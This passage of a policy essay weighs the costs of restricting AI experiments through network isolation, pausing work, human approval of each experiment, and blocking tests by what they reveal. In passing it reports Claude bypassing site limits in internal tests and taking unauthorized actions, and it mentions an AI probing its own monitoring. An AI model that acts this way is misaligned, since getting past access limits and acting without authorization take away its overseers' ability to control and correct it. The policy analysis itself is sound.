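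Some organisations have already restricted internet access during tests. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. The UK institute had normally allowed internet access in its security tests, according to Anthropic, but no longer does so as standard. In a comment on Cotra's essay, one reader asks why OpenAI didn't simply run its tests on a machine with no connection to anything else.

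Isolating an AI to restrict its experiments may also limit what developers can learn from testing it. An AI that people will use on the internet may encounter websites, other AI systems and opportunities that a simulation leaves out. If developers test it only in isolation, they may not see some of its behaviour until after release, when mistakes affect more people. They can build more realistic simulations or copy real websites onto a closed network, but both take work and neither will include everything.

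Pausing work has drawbacks too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams Anthropic had reassigned had to meet security conditions before returning to their previous work. Investigating an incident afterwards is expensive. METR estimates its inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, in addition to its three investigators' work.

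In scientific research, the time needed for human approval depends heavily on what people have to approve. GPT-5 tested 29,527 mixtures in the six main rounds of the protein project. If a person had spent five minutes approving each mixture, approval would have taken about 2,460 hours, more than a working year. Spending five minutes on each of the 480 plates instead would have taken 40 hours. Waiting a day for approval before each round would have added less than a week to a six-month project. Approving experiments by plate or by round can be practical when they are slow and come in large batches.

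Online experiments would be harder to review. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each of the 100,000 A/B tests Microsoft runs a year would take 25,000 hours, the work of about a dozen people. A large company could afford that, but a quick review of each test might not reveal what an AI could learn from the results of many tests together. And an AI agent browsing the web may take an action every few seconds, so requiring a person to approve each one would remove most of the reason for using it.

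Developers could limit the harm to useful research by restricting experiments according to what they reveal. An AI searching for a stronger alloy doesn't need to find out how its own monitoring works, which of a company's doors are unlocked or what a stranger will do when deceived, so blocking those tests would hardly hinder its work. Research on computer security and persuasion does need some of those tests, so the restrictions would hinder it more. Researchers could still do much of it on systems whose owners have agreed, and with volunteers who know they are in a study.

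If only one company accepts these drawbacks, it may fall behind its competitors. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed or paused some training and releases and signed a joint letter about pacing development, but that neither is stopping.
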